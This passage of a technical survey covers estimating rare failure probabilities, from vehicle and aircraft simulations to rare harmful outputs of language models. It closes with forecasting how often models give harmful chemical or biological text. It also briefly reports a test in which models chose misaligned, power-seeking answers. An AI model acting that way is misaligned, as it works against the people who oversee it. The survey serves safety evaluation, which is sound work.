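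Another way to reduce the number of parameters, suggested by Scher and Trügler, is to perturb only the leading principal components, the combinations of features along which the data vary most. They concede that this does not work for white noise, and the error can be enormous. With 3,072 features, the 30 leading components contain about 1% of the variance of white noise. Suppose the failure boundary is flat and one standard deviation away, so that p is 16%. If the direction towards the boundary is unrelated to the components, about 1% of its squared length lies within them, and restricting the noise to them reduces p to about 2 × 10^−24. If the direction lies entirely within the components, p stays at 16%.

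A tester who expects white noise should therefore perturb all 3,072 features, which by itself requires no extra draws.

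## Simulation tests of vehicles and control systems

The controller of a car or an aircraft acts repeatedly during a run and can be disturbed each time, whereas a classifier gives one answer to one input. If k disturbances act at each of T time steps, a run has kT random inputs. One of the aircraft tests below has six sensor errors at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 random inputs.

Each draw also requires a whole simulation. At one minute per run, plain Monte Carlo would take about 19 years on one processor to measure a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%.

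Importance sampling reduces the number of runs, but the importance weight of a run is a product with one factor for every time step, so small errors in the proposal multiply. With 1,200 inputs, widening every disturbance to variance 1.5 gives an average squared weight of about 5 × 10^30. A proposal can avoid this if only a few combinations of disturbances matter and it changes only those, or if the tester knows where failures lie and changes the disturbances only when that makes a difference.

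### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict an agent's probability of failure from a run's starting conditions. They tested agents trained by trial and error in two simulators. One agent drives a car around a randomly generated track, described by 12 numbers, and fails if it hits a wall. The other must keep a humanoid body with 21 degrees of freedom from falling, starting from a random pose. In the median case, the car crashed about once in 1,000 runs and the humanoid fell once in 110,000.

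The humanoid agent had trained for just under 300,000 runs. A random test of that length would produce about three falls, far too few to train a predictor. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained it on records from the agent's own training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. The predictor's inputs are the starting conditions, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions at the time.

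This works only if the weaker versions fail under similar conditions to the finished agent. But the predictor does not have to get the finished agent's overall failure rate right. If the chance of failure is the difficulty of the starting conditions multiplied by the fragility of the agent, an error in the fragility multiplies every prediction by the same factor. The order of the predictions and the proposal built from them stay the same.

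To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate the failure probability p, the tester uses the predictor f as follows:

1. Draw starting conditions x from their original distribution, and keep each with probability √f(x).
2. Run the agent on those that remain.
3. Give each failure the weight C/√f(x), where C is the average of √f over the original distribution, and average over all the runs.

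The square root appears because the same starting conditions x can lead to success in one run and failure in the next, with failure probability f(x). The optimal proposal g minimises ∫ f(x) q(x)²/g(x) dx, where q is the original density, and is proportional to √f(x) q(x). If the starting conditions fully determined the outcome, f would always be 0 or 1, and this would be the zero-variance proposal.

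Only the second step requires simulation. The method also preserves the original distribution of any feature that the predictor does not use and that is independent of the other features.

| Task | Runs to find a failure: random | With predictor | Runs to estimate p within a factor of 3: random | With predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

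Across five agents, the median search savings were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The estimates reached the stated accuracy in 95% of repetitions, with savings of 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid. Estimation benefits less because it has to sample every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. Measured in hours, the search savings were 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the humanoid, including the time to train the predictor but not the time to collect its data, which already existed.

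Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against 5 million plain runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. This is good evidence that the predictor did not miss a large share of the failures in these two tasks. The tester controls only 12 inputs in the driving task, so the gain there must come mainly from knowing where failures lie.

### Safeguards against a wrong predictor

If the predictor gives some dangerous conditions a risk close to zero, the proposal rarely draws them and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing √f with f^α, where a smaller α makes the proposal less selective. Training the predictor on weaker agents also helps, because its predictions then tend to be too high. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that compares each pose with its 32 nearest neighbours in the training data and raises the predicted risk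 when the pose is unlike any of them.

They also suggest running plain Monte Carlo in parallel and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures. This requires at most twice as many runs as plain sampling. But it does little to reveal a kind of failure that the predictor misses. In 15,000 plain runs, the humanoid has only about a 13% chance of falling even once, so the tester would nearly always rely on the predictor.

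The predictor also helped choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. In a plain test, 36 of them never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as robust as the one chosen with the plain test. Robustness did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would not have been a good substitute.

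### Random drivers on a simulated highway

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested a self-driving car among five other vehicles on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of highway. A neural network trained on recordings of human drivers controls the other vehicles. The random inputs are 404 weights in the last layer of that network and, for each of the six vehicles, four numbers that set its starting position, direction and speed. These add up to 428 inputs, although the paper gives the total as about 500. The weights stay fixed during a run, so a longer run does not add dimensions.

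A run counts as dangerous if the time left before a collision falls below a threshold. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to fit a proposal distribution that produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. Under this proposal, surrounding vehicles boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20% faster. To keep the importance weights usable and the drivers realistic, O'Kelly and colleagues let the mean of each network weight move by at most 0.01 and did not change the spread. The gain therefore comes from partial knowledge of where failures lie, and the large number of inputs limits how much the proposal can use that knowledge.

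For a simulated car that steers by lidar (laser range-finding), plain sampling with 1.3 million runs gave an estimate of 12.4 ± 3.1 per million (± standard error) for the probability of the rarest event. With 100,000 runs, sampling from the fitted proposal distribution gave 19.8 ± 8.9 per million, and plain sampling gave 20 ± 14.1. But fitting the proposal took another 500,000 runs. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million, half that of the fitted proposal.

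The comparison is better for a car that steers by camera images, where fitting took 20,000 runs and the final estimate 50,000. At the rarest level, the standard error fell from 46 to 18 per million. However, the proposal's estimates were lower than the plain ones at all four reported levels, and less than half as large at one of them. Either chance or missed failures could explain this, and O'Kelly and colleagues give no larger plain run for this car that would show which.

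### Rockets and racing cars

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) uses a method related to splitting. It replaces the hard cut-off at each stage with a smoothly growing penalty, so the samples can follow the gradient of the score. A neural network reshapes the distribution of samples to resemble a standard Gaussian, which makes it easier to move the samples and to compare neighbouring stages.

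On each problem, every method had the same budget of between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations. The table gives each method's typical relative error over ten trials, calculated from its mean-square error.

| System | Random inputs | p | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 2 | 1.6 × 10^−5 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
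| Rocket landing, design 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10^−4 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent A | 24 | 2.5 × 10^−5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent B | 24 | 9.5 × 10^−6 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The number of inputs is a poor guide to difficulty in these tests. Splitting did well on the rockets, which have 100 inputs describing gusts of wind, but worse than plain sampling on the hill problem, which has only two. The failing region in the hill problem is very irregular, so it is hard to move samples through it. Most rocket failures came from gusts at high and medium altitude, which suggests that far fewer than 100 directions matter. Compared with plain sampling, neural bridge sampling reduced the variance about 108-fold for the first rocket but only five- to eightfold for the racing agents.

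The reference values for the hill and the rockets come from 50 million plain runs each. The racing simulations take up to a minute each, so Sinha and colleagues used 2 million. At these failure rates, 2 million runs produce about 50 failures for agent A and 19 for agent B. They therefore reported only the variance for the racing agents, so those two rows would not show whether an estimate was consistently too low.

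The two racing agents, which drive on randomly generated tracks, had almost the same average reward, about 900, but agent A's estimated chance of a reward below 150 was 2.6 times higher.

### The curse of rarity

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) defines the curse of rarity as the problem that dangerous events are so uncommon that most driving data contain little information about them. Liu and Feng call it completely different from the curse of dimensionality, but the version published in 2024, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, includes high-dimensional spaces in its definition of rarity.

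It is clearer to treat rarity and dimension separately. Rarity alone determines how many plain draws a tester needs for a given relative error, so the hill problem is hard to measure even with only two inputs. Dimension matters once the tester looks for a better proposal distribution. Liu and Feng make a good case that each problem obstructs the usual remedy for the other. Importance sampling can overcome rarity, but its variance can grow exponentially with dimension, which has confined most such tests to short scenes with few vehicles. Deep learning can handle high dimension, but rare events give it too few examples to learn from.

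Their theorem concerns the second obstacle. A neural network learns by following a gradient averaged over many examples. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the examples are critical, and that the rest, which show ordinary driving, contribute nothing to this gradient on average. Replacing the ordinary contributions with zero then leaves the average unchanged. If ordinary examples are also as noisy as critical ones, the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/ρ, which is a million when ρ is 10^−6.

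Discarding safe runs helps to train a model that makes failures more common, but it does not make it easier to estimate the failure probability p by counting failures, because safe runs already count as zero. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the traffic around a car under test. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, explains that the training removes long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), a test car then meets more rare events in less time.

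Feng and colleagues tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with virtual vehicles, and reported that evaluation was 10^3 to 10^5 times faster. US drivers crash on average about 1.9 times per million miles. Measuring such a rate to within 10% takes about 53 million miles of ordinary driving, so a speed-up of that size would cut the distance to between 530 and 53,000 miles.

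Altering the virtual vehicles' behavior only at critical moments can also reduce the effective number of random inputs. Time steps at which the vehicles behave normally contribute a factor of exactly 1 to the importance weight. If each altered step has an average squared factor of 1.5, altering all 1,000 steps of a run gives an average squared weight of about 10^176, while altering five gives 7.6. This reduction in dimension depends on being able to identify the critical moments.

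### Proposals that depend on the current state

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) use a proposal that depends on the current state of the simulation. At each time step, a small neural network takes the state and returns the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, and the method samples the next disturbance from it. In their tests on an F-16 fighter jet, the network maps a state of 13 numbers to a distribution over six disturbances, whereas a conventional proposal would need a distribution over all 1,200 disturbances in the simulation.

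They compared the method with plain sampling and with a version of the cross-entropy method that uses the same proposal in every state. The table gives the average size of the relative error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| System | Disturbances × steps | p | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 × 20 | 2.0 × 10^−5 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
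| Car at a crosswalk | 5 × 100 | 5.9 × 10^−5 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1 × 40 | 2.2 × 10^−5 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6 × 200 | 6.6 × 10^−5 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The reference values come from 10 million plain runs. These yield only about 200 failures for the pendulum, so its reference value is uncertain by about 7%. The 6% error is within that uncertainty, so this check cannot confirm any better accuracy.

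The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy proposal pushed it only one way, and its estimates were about half the true value in all ten trials, with very little spread. A tester without the reference value would have mistaken this consistency for accuracy. The state-dependent proposal pushes the pendulum in whichever direction it is already leaning, so one simple rule covers both kinds of failure. For the F-16, the proposal increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulls up, which delays the manoeuvre.

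The gain comes from knowing where failures lie. The current state provides most of that information, which also makes the learning problem much smaller. But the importance weight is still a product over all time steps, so a proposal distribution that was slightly wrong at every step would still fail in a long simulation.

### Low-rank mixtures

Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, reduce the dimension directly by using a mixture of eight Gaussians as the proposal distribution. Each Gaussian can have a different variance in each of eight learned directions and has the same variance in all the others. With 202 inputs, describing the shape of one such Gaussian takes about 1,600 numbers, compared with 20,503 for a full covariance matrix.

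They fitted full and low-rank mixtures by the cross-entropy method and repeated each test 50 times. Estimates from the full mixtures averaged less than 1% of the true value. On four tests with 40 to 200 inputs, the low-rank mixtures gave averages within about 2% of the true value. Each of these estimates used 30,000 runs, and they typically varied by 2–3%, whereas estimates from plain sampling would have varied by about 19%.

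These four tests suit the method unusually well. Two of them have four flat failure boundaries that depend on only two directions, whether there are 40 or 60 inputs. The other two concern the position of an oscillating mass after two seconds. Its spring is nearly linear at these displacements, so the position is close to a single weighted sum of the 100 or 200 inputs.

The fifth test, a simulated F-16 with 202 inputs describing its starting angles and sensor drift, was much harder. The aircraft can fail by hitting the ground or stalling. The low-rank estimates, each from about 69,000 runs, varied widely and averaged 49% below the reference value of 6.1 × 10^−4. Plain sampling with as many runs would have had a relative error of about 15%. The low-rank mixtures found both kinds of failure, while the full ones found only stalls, so the low-rank mixtures may be more useful for discovering failures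 than for measuring p.

### Certifying safe starting states

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, consider a set of starting states that a simplified model classifies as safe. They estimate how often a more accurate simulation would fail from those states. First they learn roughly where the failures lie. Then they draw a share α of the starting states from that region and the rest from the original distribution, so no importance weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With N draws and an allowed error rate β, their upper bound on p is

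Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)(1 − α)),

where Z is the average of the weighted outcomes and V is their variance. (The printed theorem places the last term under the square root, but the proof has it in the right place.) The bound remains valid even if the learned region misses some failures, which an ordinary importance-sampling estimate cannot promise.

The drawback of this protection is the last term, which does not shrink when no failures turn up. With α = 0.15 and 95% confidence, showing that p is below one in a million takes at least 10 million draws, while plain sampling needs about 3 million draws with no failures. The method is therefore better suited to tightening a bound on moderately rare failures than to certifying that failures are extremely rare.

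Both of their examples are of the moderate kind. In the first, a car must brake behind another, and p is 0.845%. In the second, a quadrotor drone must stay within a range of heights, and p is about 1.37%. They checked both values with 100 million plain runs. For the drone, a million draws with their method gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The drone's state has 12 dimensions, but the requirement concerns only its height, and the failing region they learned has two dimensions. The problem was therefore already effectively low-dimensional, and the remaining gain came from locating the failures.

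### The simulator's distribution and the road's

All these methods estimate how often a system fails under the distribution built into the simulator. More runs bring the estimate closer to that rate, which may differ from the failure rate on the road. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the simulator's distribution and the real one could lead to overconfidence. One example is their hill-climbing car, whose controller was formally proven to succeed from a range of starting positions if the car started at rest. When they added a small random starting speed, the controller failed 16 times in a million.

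Estimates of rare failure probabilities are especially sensitive to differences between the simulator and reality. Suppose a simulator underestimates the standard deviation of a Gaussian disturbance by 10%, and the system fails when the disturbance exceeds 5 times the simulator's standard deviation. The true failure probability is then about 12 times the simulated one. If the threshold were only 1 times the simulator's standard deviation, the simulated probability would be 16% and the true one 18%.

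The failure probability p also depends on how disturbances persist over time. Consider a controller that fails when the average sensor error over 200 steps exceeds 0.3 standard deviations. If the simulator draws a new error at every step, the errors largely cancel and p is about 1 in 90,000. If the real sensor has one random error that stays constant throughout the run, p is 38%. Simulating 200 independent errors instead of one adds dimensions that make the system look far safer than it is.

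Feng and colleagues tested a real car among virtual vehicles, which removes the need to simulate the car, but the traffic still comes from a model. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their search can find dangerous situations even if the traffic model is inaccurate. This is reasonable for finding failures, since an engineer can examine each one, but estimating p requires a traffic model with accurate probabilities.

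Liu and Feng point out that a simulator may have to make other drivers behave dangerously with a probability of around one in a million. Measuring such a probability to within 10% from traffic recordings would take about 100 million observed occasions, and no amount of simulation can replace those observations.

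## Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^L possible prompts of L tokens. The small models in the first experiments below have V = 48,262, so there are about 10^150 possible prompts of 32 tokens. As before, the number of possible prompts affects the search for failures but not the error of plain Monte Carlo. Text adds two problems that images and sensor readings do not have.

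### Text as a perturbation space

The first problem is that text is discrete. A tester can add a little noise to a pixel but cannot move slightly from one word towards another. The smallest change replaces, inserts or deletes a token, and a gradient only roughly predicts its effect. Replacing one token of a 32-token prompt gives about 1.5 million variants, which take 26 minutes to test at a thousand runs per second. Replacing two gives about 1.2 × 10^12, which take 37 years.

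The second problem is the lack of an agreed perturbation distribution. The manufacturer's error specification is a reasonable start for a thermometer, but a tester could perturb a prompt by drawing random typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases, or could draw entirely new prompts from a log of past use. Each choice gives a different failure probability p for the same model. Some changes should also alter the output, because adding "not" to a question, for example, can reverse the correct answer.

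### Randomness in the prompt and in the reply

Language models usually choose each token of a reply at random, according to probabilities that they compute from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce a failure on one occasion and not on the next. If D(x) is the probability of drawing prompt x, and r(x) is the chance that a reply to x is a failure, then

p = Σ D(x) r(x),

where the sum runs over all prompts.

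Models that fail in very different ways can have the same p. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, while a second model has a 0.1% chance of failing each time it replies to any prompt. Both have p = 0.1%. But if a user picks a prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times, the first model has a 0.1% chance of failing at least once and the second has a 63% chance.

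Researchers have studied three versions of the problem: random prompts with a deterministic reply, a fixed prompt with random replies, and random prompts with random replies.

### Four ways to estimate the probability of a rare token

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) removed the randomness in the reply by having their models always output the most probable next token. A failure occurs when that token is a particular target token. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers.

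They also define each of their eight prompt distributions exactly, by specifying the probability of every token at every position and drawing each token independently. The prompts resemble, for example, strings of hexadecimal characters, Spanish text or fragments of Python code. The tester can therefore draw as many prompts as needed and calculate the probability of any prompt, which is needed to compute importance weights.

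Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts per distribution to get reference values. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and gave each estimation method only 2^16 (65,536) model runs per target.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Both rely on the target token's logit, the score the model assigns to that token before converting all tokens' scores into probabilities.

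- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit. It then makes the helpful tokens more likely, one position at a time. The positions remain independent, so the method cannot represent a combination of tokens that works only together.
- **Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** draws whole prompts with probability proportional to D(x) exp(s(x)/T), where s(x) is the target's logit and T controls how strongly the method favours high logits. A Markov chain produces these prompts by proposing one token replacement at a time, so it can find combinations.

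The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random prompts, record its activations, and extrapolate from these to values that would produce the target.

- **Gaussian Logit Difference** records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each prompt. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates how often the gap would close.
- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** works with the model's last internal vector, which has 512 numbers. It rescales the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated, and finds the shortest vector that would produce the target, much as an engineer looks for a design point. It then splits each recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder, and combines every part with every remainder. From 65,536 prompts, this gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the fraction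 that produce the target.

QLD replaces a space of perhaps 10^150 prompts with a continuous 512-dimensional space. However, it treats the pieces as independent when recombining them, although the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated.

### The scoring rule and the original ranking

Wu and Hilton score an estimate e of a true probability p by the Itakura-Saito loss:

loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate e equals the true probability p. It depends only on the ratio of the two, so a tenfold error in a given direction gives the same loss at 10^−5 as at 10^−9. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, while one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has infinite loss.

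Plain sampling does badly because almost every estimate it gives is zero. With 65,536 runs, a token with probability 10^−5 has a 48% chance of appearing, and one with probability 10^−9 has a chance of about 1 in 15,000. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton replace each method's estimate e with a·e^c + b, where a, b and c are fitted to the known probabilities of the other target tokens. This turns all the zeros into the same constant, so plain sampling scores about as well as guessing one number for every token.

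Wu and Hilton found that both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD. QLD beat Gaussian Logit Difference, which was hardly better than the constant guess. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. They attribute this to larger models depending more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores.

### The ranking without known answers

Fitting the adjustment requires the true probabilities, which a tester who needs these methods does not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore repeated the comparison with unadjusted estimates and a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved QLD's results.

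They added a fifth method, GA-AMLS, which applies splitting to the model's last internal vector. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. Each level keeps the top 40% of 2,000 samples, so reaching a probability of 10^−9 takes about 23 levels. The table gives average losses over the eight prompt distributions. The losses in the first three rows penalise overestimates and underestimates about equally, and those in the last three penalise underestimates more heavily.

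| Penalty and model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Equal, 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Equal, 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Unequal, 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| Unequal, 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Unequal, 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

With equal penalties, the original ranking was reversed, and QLD beat both importance-sampling methods in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt distribution. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the target, so it returned zero. The size of the gap depends partly on the finite penalty that Parulekar and Liu chose for a zero, but an estimate of zero is of little use to someone who wants to know how rare a failure is.

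The two better methods are still inaccurate. With equal penalties, a method that overestimated every probability about 110-fold would have a loss of 17, and one that overestimated by a factor of about 1,300 would have a loss of 67. QLD performs best when underestimates are penalized more heavily because it overestimates. GA-AMLS is closer to the true probabilities on average, but its estimates for some tokens are more than a thousand times too low.

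These large underestimates come mainly from the assumed distribution of the internal vectors. GA-AMLS's estimates were too low by a factor of at least 1,000 for 11 of 12 difficult hexadecimal targets with a normal distribution, for 1 with the heavier-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu normally used, and for none with a still heavier tail. Repeated runs would not have revealed the problem, because they gave similar estimates. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors, measured on a logarithmic scale.

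GA-AMLS also needed 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations per estimate as QLD. Its advantage is less certain than the table suggests because the reference values are noisy. A token with probability 10^−9 appears only about four times in 2^32 prompts. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens with few appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD for every model under equal penalties, although it kept its lead when they gave more weight to the rarest tokens.

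### Estimating without samples

Importance sampling can't estimate a failure probability without finding failures, and some failures may be practically impossible to find. For example, a model might misbehave only when a 256-bit cryptographic hash of the prompt equals a stored value. No known search would find such a prompt, but someone who understood the mechanism could see that the failure probability is about 10^−77 for random prompts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights.

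Its main result so far is for random networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their method never runs the network on an input. It describes the distribution of values in each layer by its cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the means and covariances and continues with higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution:

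1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution, which are known exactly.
2. At each matrix multiplication, calculate how the weights transform the cumulants.
3. At each activation function, approximate the cumulants of its output, keeping terms only up to a chosen order K.
4. At the last layer, read off the mean.

For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n^K, where n is both the width of the network and the number of inputs. The approximation improves as n grows because each neuron sums more small contributions, which brings the total closer to a normal distribution.

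To test rare events, Wu and colleagues used networks with 256 inputs and made the last layer output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean output was the small probability of exceeding 3. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 plain samples, the method estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with a relative error below 30%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 6 million samples to reach that error. The method lost its advantage over the simpler alternatives for probabilities below about 2 in 100 million.

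These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method is often slower than plain sampling in actual running time, because nobody has optimised the code. Depth is a bigger obstacle. For networks with four hidden layers, the best versions needed 10 to 100 times less computation than sampling, but for networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

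The method is harder to apply to trained networks because it assumes that most departures from a normal distribution are small enough to ignore, and training can make a few specific ones important. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests giving the algorithm extra information, updated at every training step, about which departures to track, but it has not yet made this work. Even very small trained networks, such as those in ARC's *AlgZoo*, are difficult. The models in this collection have fewer than 1,500 parameters each, yet for most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, ARC would regard matching the accuracy of random sampling as a major breakthrough.

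The methods with measured results on trained language models still start from samples. QLD and GA-AMLS are a compromise, since they sample ordinary prompts and calculate the rest from the models' internal vectors.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

When the prompt is fixed, the tester knows the exact distribution of replies, because the model gives the probability of every possible next token. Importance sampling can therefore draw replies from an altered copy of the model (the proposal) and calculate each weight exactly. But the weight is a product of one factor per token, so small errors in the proposal multiply over a long reply, as they do over a long simulation. If the average squared factor is 1.1 per token, a 500-token reply has an average squared weight of about 5 × 10^20.

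In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) create the altered copy by using gradients to change the model's weights so that the event becomes more common. They tested models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10^−9, and each with an independently estimated reference probability. These models are far larger than Wu and Hilton's, and the events involve an agent's sequence of random outputs instead of a single token.

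Parulekar and Liu describe a related study by Angell and colleagues (2026) that estimates how often a model's replies to one prompt are harmful. It also samples replies from altered models and weights them to correct for the alteration, which requires substantially fewer samples than plain sampling.

Two other approaches avoid a separately trained proposal. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Markov chain that proposes edits to a reply and accepts or rejects each one, with the prompt fixed. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but regularly shifts computation towards unfinished replies that look more likely to end in the rare event. They report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.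 Their method resembles splitting and uses the model's internal signals as the score, so a misleading signal could probably direct computation to the wrong replies.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict the highest risk among those millions from the test prompts. For each test prompt x, it measures the elicitation probability r(x), which is the probability that a reply to x shows the unwanted behavior. This gives much more information than one reply per prompt, because a prompt that fails once in 10,000 replies will almost always look safe after a single reply.

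For a specific reply, r(x) takes only one run to measure, since the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. The forecast then has four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability r into a score ψ = −ln(−ln r), which rises as r rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the fraction of test prompts that score at least as high.
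3. Fit a straight line, ln(fraction) = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, set the fraction to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting back gives r = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. For the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the fraction of draws above a threshold falls in nearly a straight line as the threshold rises through the upper tail. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel case for their scores.

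Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8 and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 10^−6. For simplicity, fit the line to these two points only, which gives a = −8.0 and b = −27.9. The exponent then shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Prompts n | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 (measured) |
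| 1,000 | 10^−6 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10^−4.5, or 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 10^−3.4, or 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−2.5, or 0.3% |

(The paper's printed formula for ψ has the wrong sign for b. In this example it would forecast 99% for 100,000 prompts.)

Many prompts that are each unlikely to cause a failure can together make one likely. If a million prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this aggregate risk as well as the risk from the most dangerous prompt. They also forecast a third quantity, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold.

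### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and measured how likely Anthropic's models were to give one specific harmful sentence. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from larger sets. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, whereas the baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table converts each method's average error from a logarithmic scale into a factor.

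| Forecast | Tail fit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The tail fit is much better than the baseline, especially for the share of prompts above a threshold. It also improves with more data, with the average error for the highest elicitation probability falling from about 105-fold with 100 test prompts to 22-fold with 1,000. The tail fit underestimated this probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

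Jones and colleagues say that 72% of their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. Given the average error, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 100 on average. A developer could therefore get mostly good forecasts and occasionally a very bad one, without being able to tell them apart.

The errors were smaller in a test of misaligned choices, such as an AI model acting to gain power. The model answered multiple-choice questions under many different system prompts, the instructions a developer gives it before a conversation. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. But many of these questions were easy to forecast because the model already chose the misaligned answer during the small test. When no system prompt in the small test had made that answer the more likely one, the average error was 14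 points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

### When the fitted tail misleads

Small errors in the highest scores cause larger errors in longer forecasts. If the top prompt's elicitation probability in the example above were 10^−5.5 instead of 10^−6, or about three times higher, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 0.04% to 0.25%, and the forecast for a billion prompts from 9% to 26%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but all ten come from the same small test.

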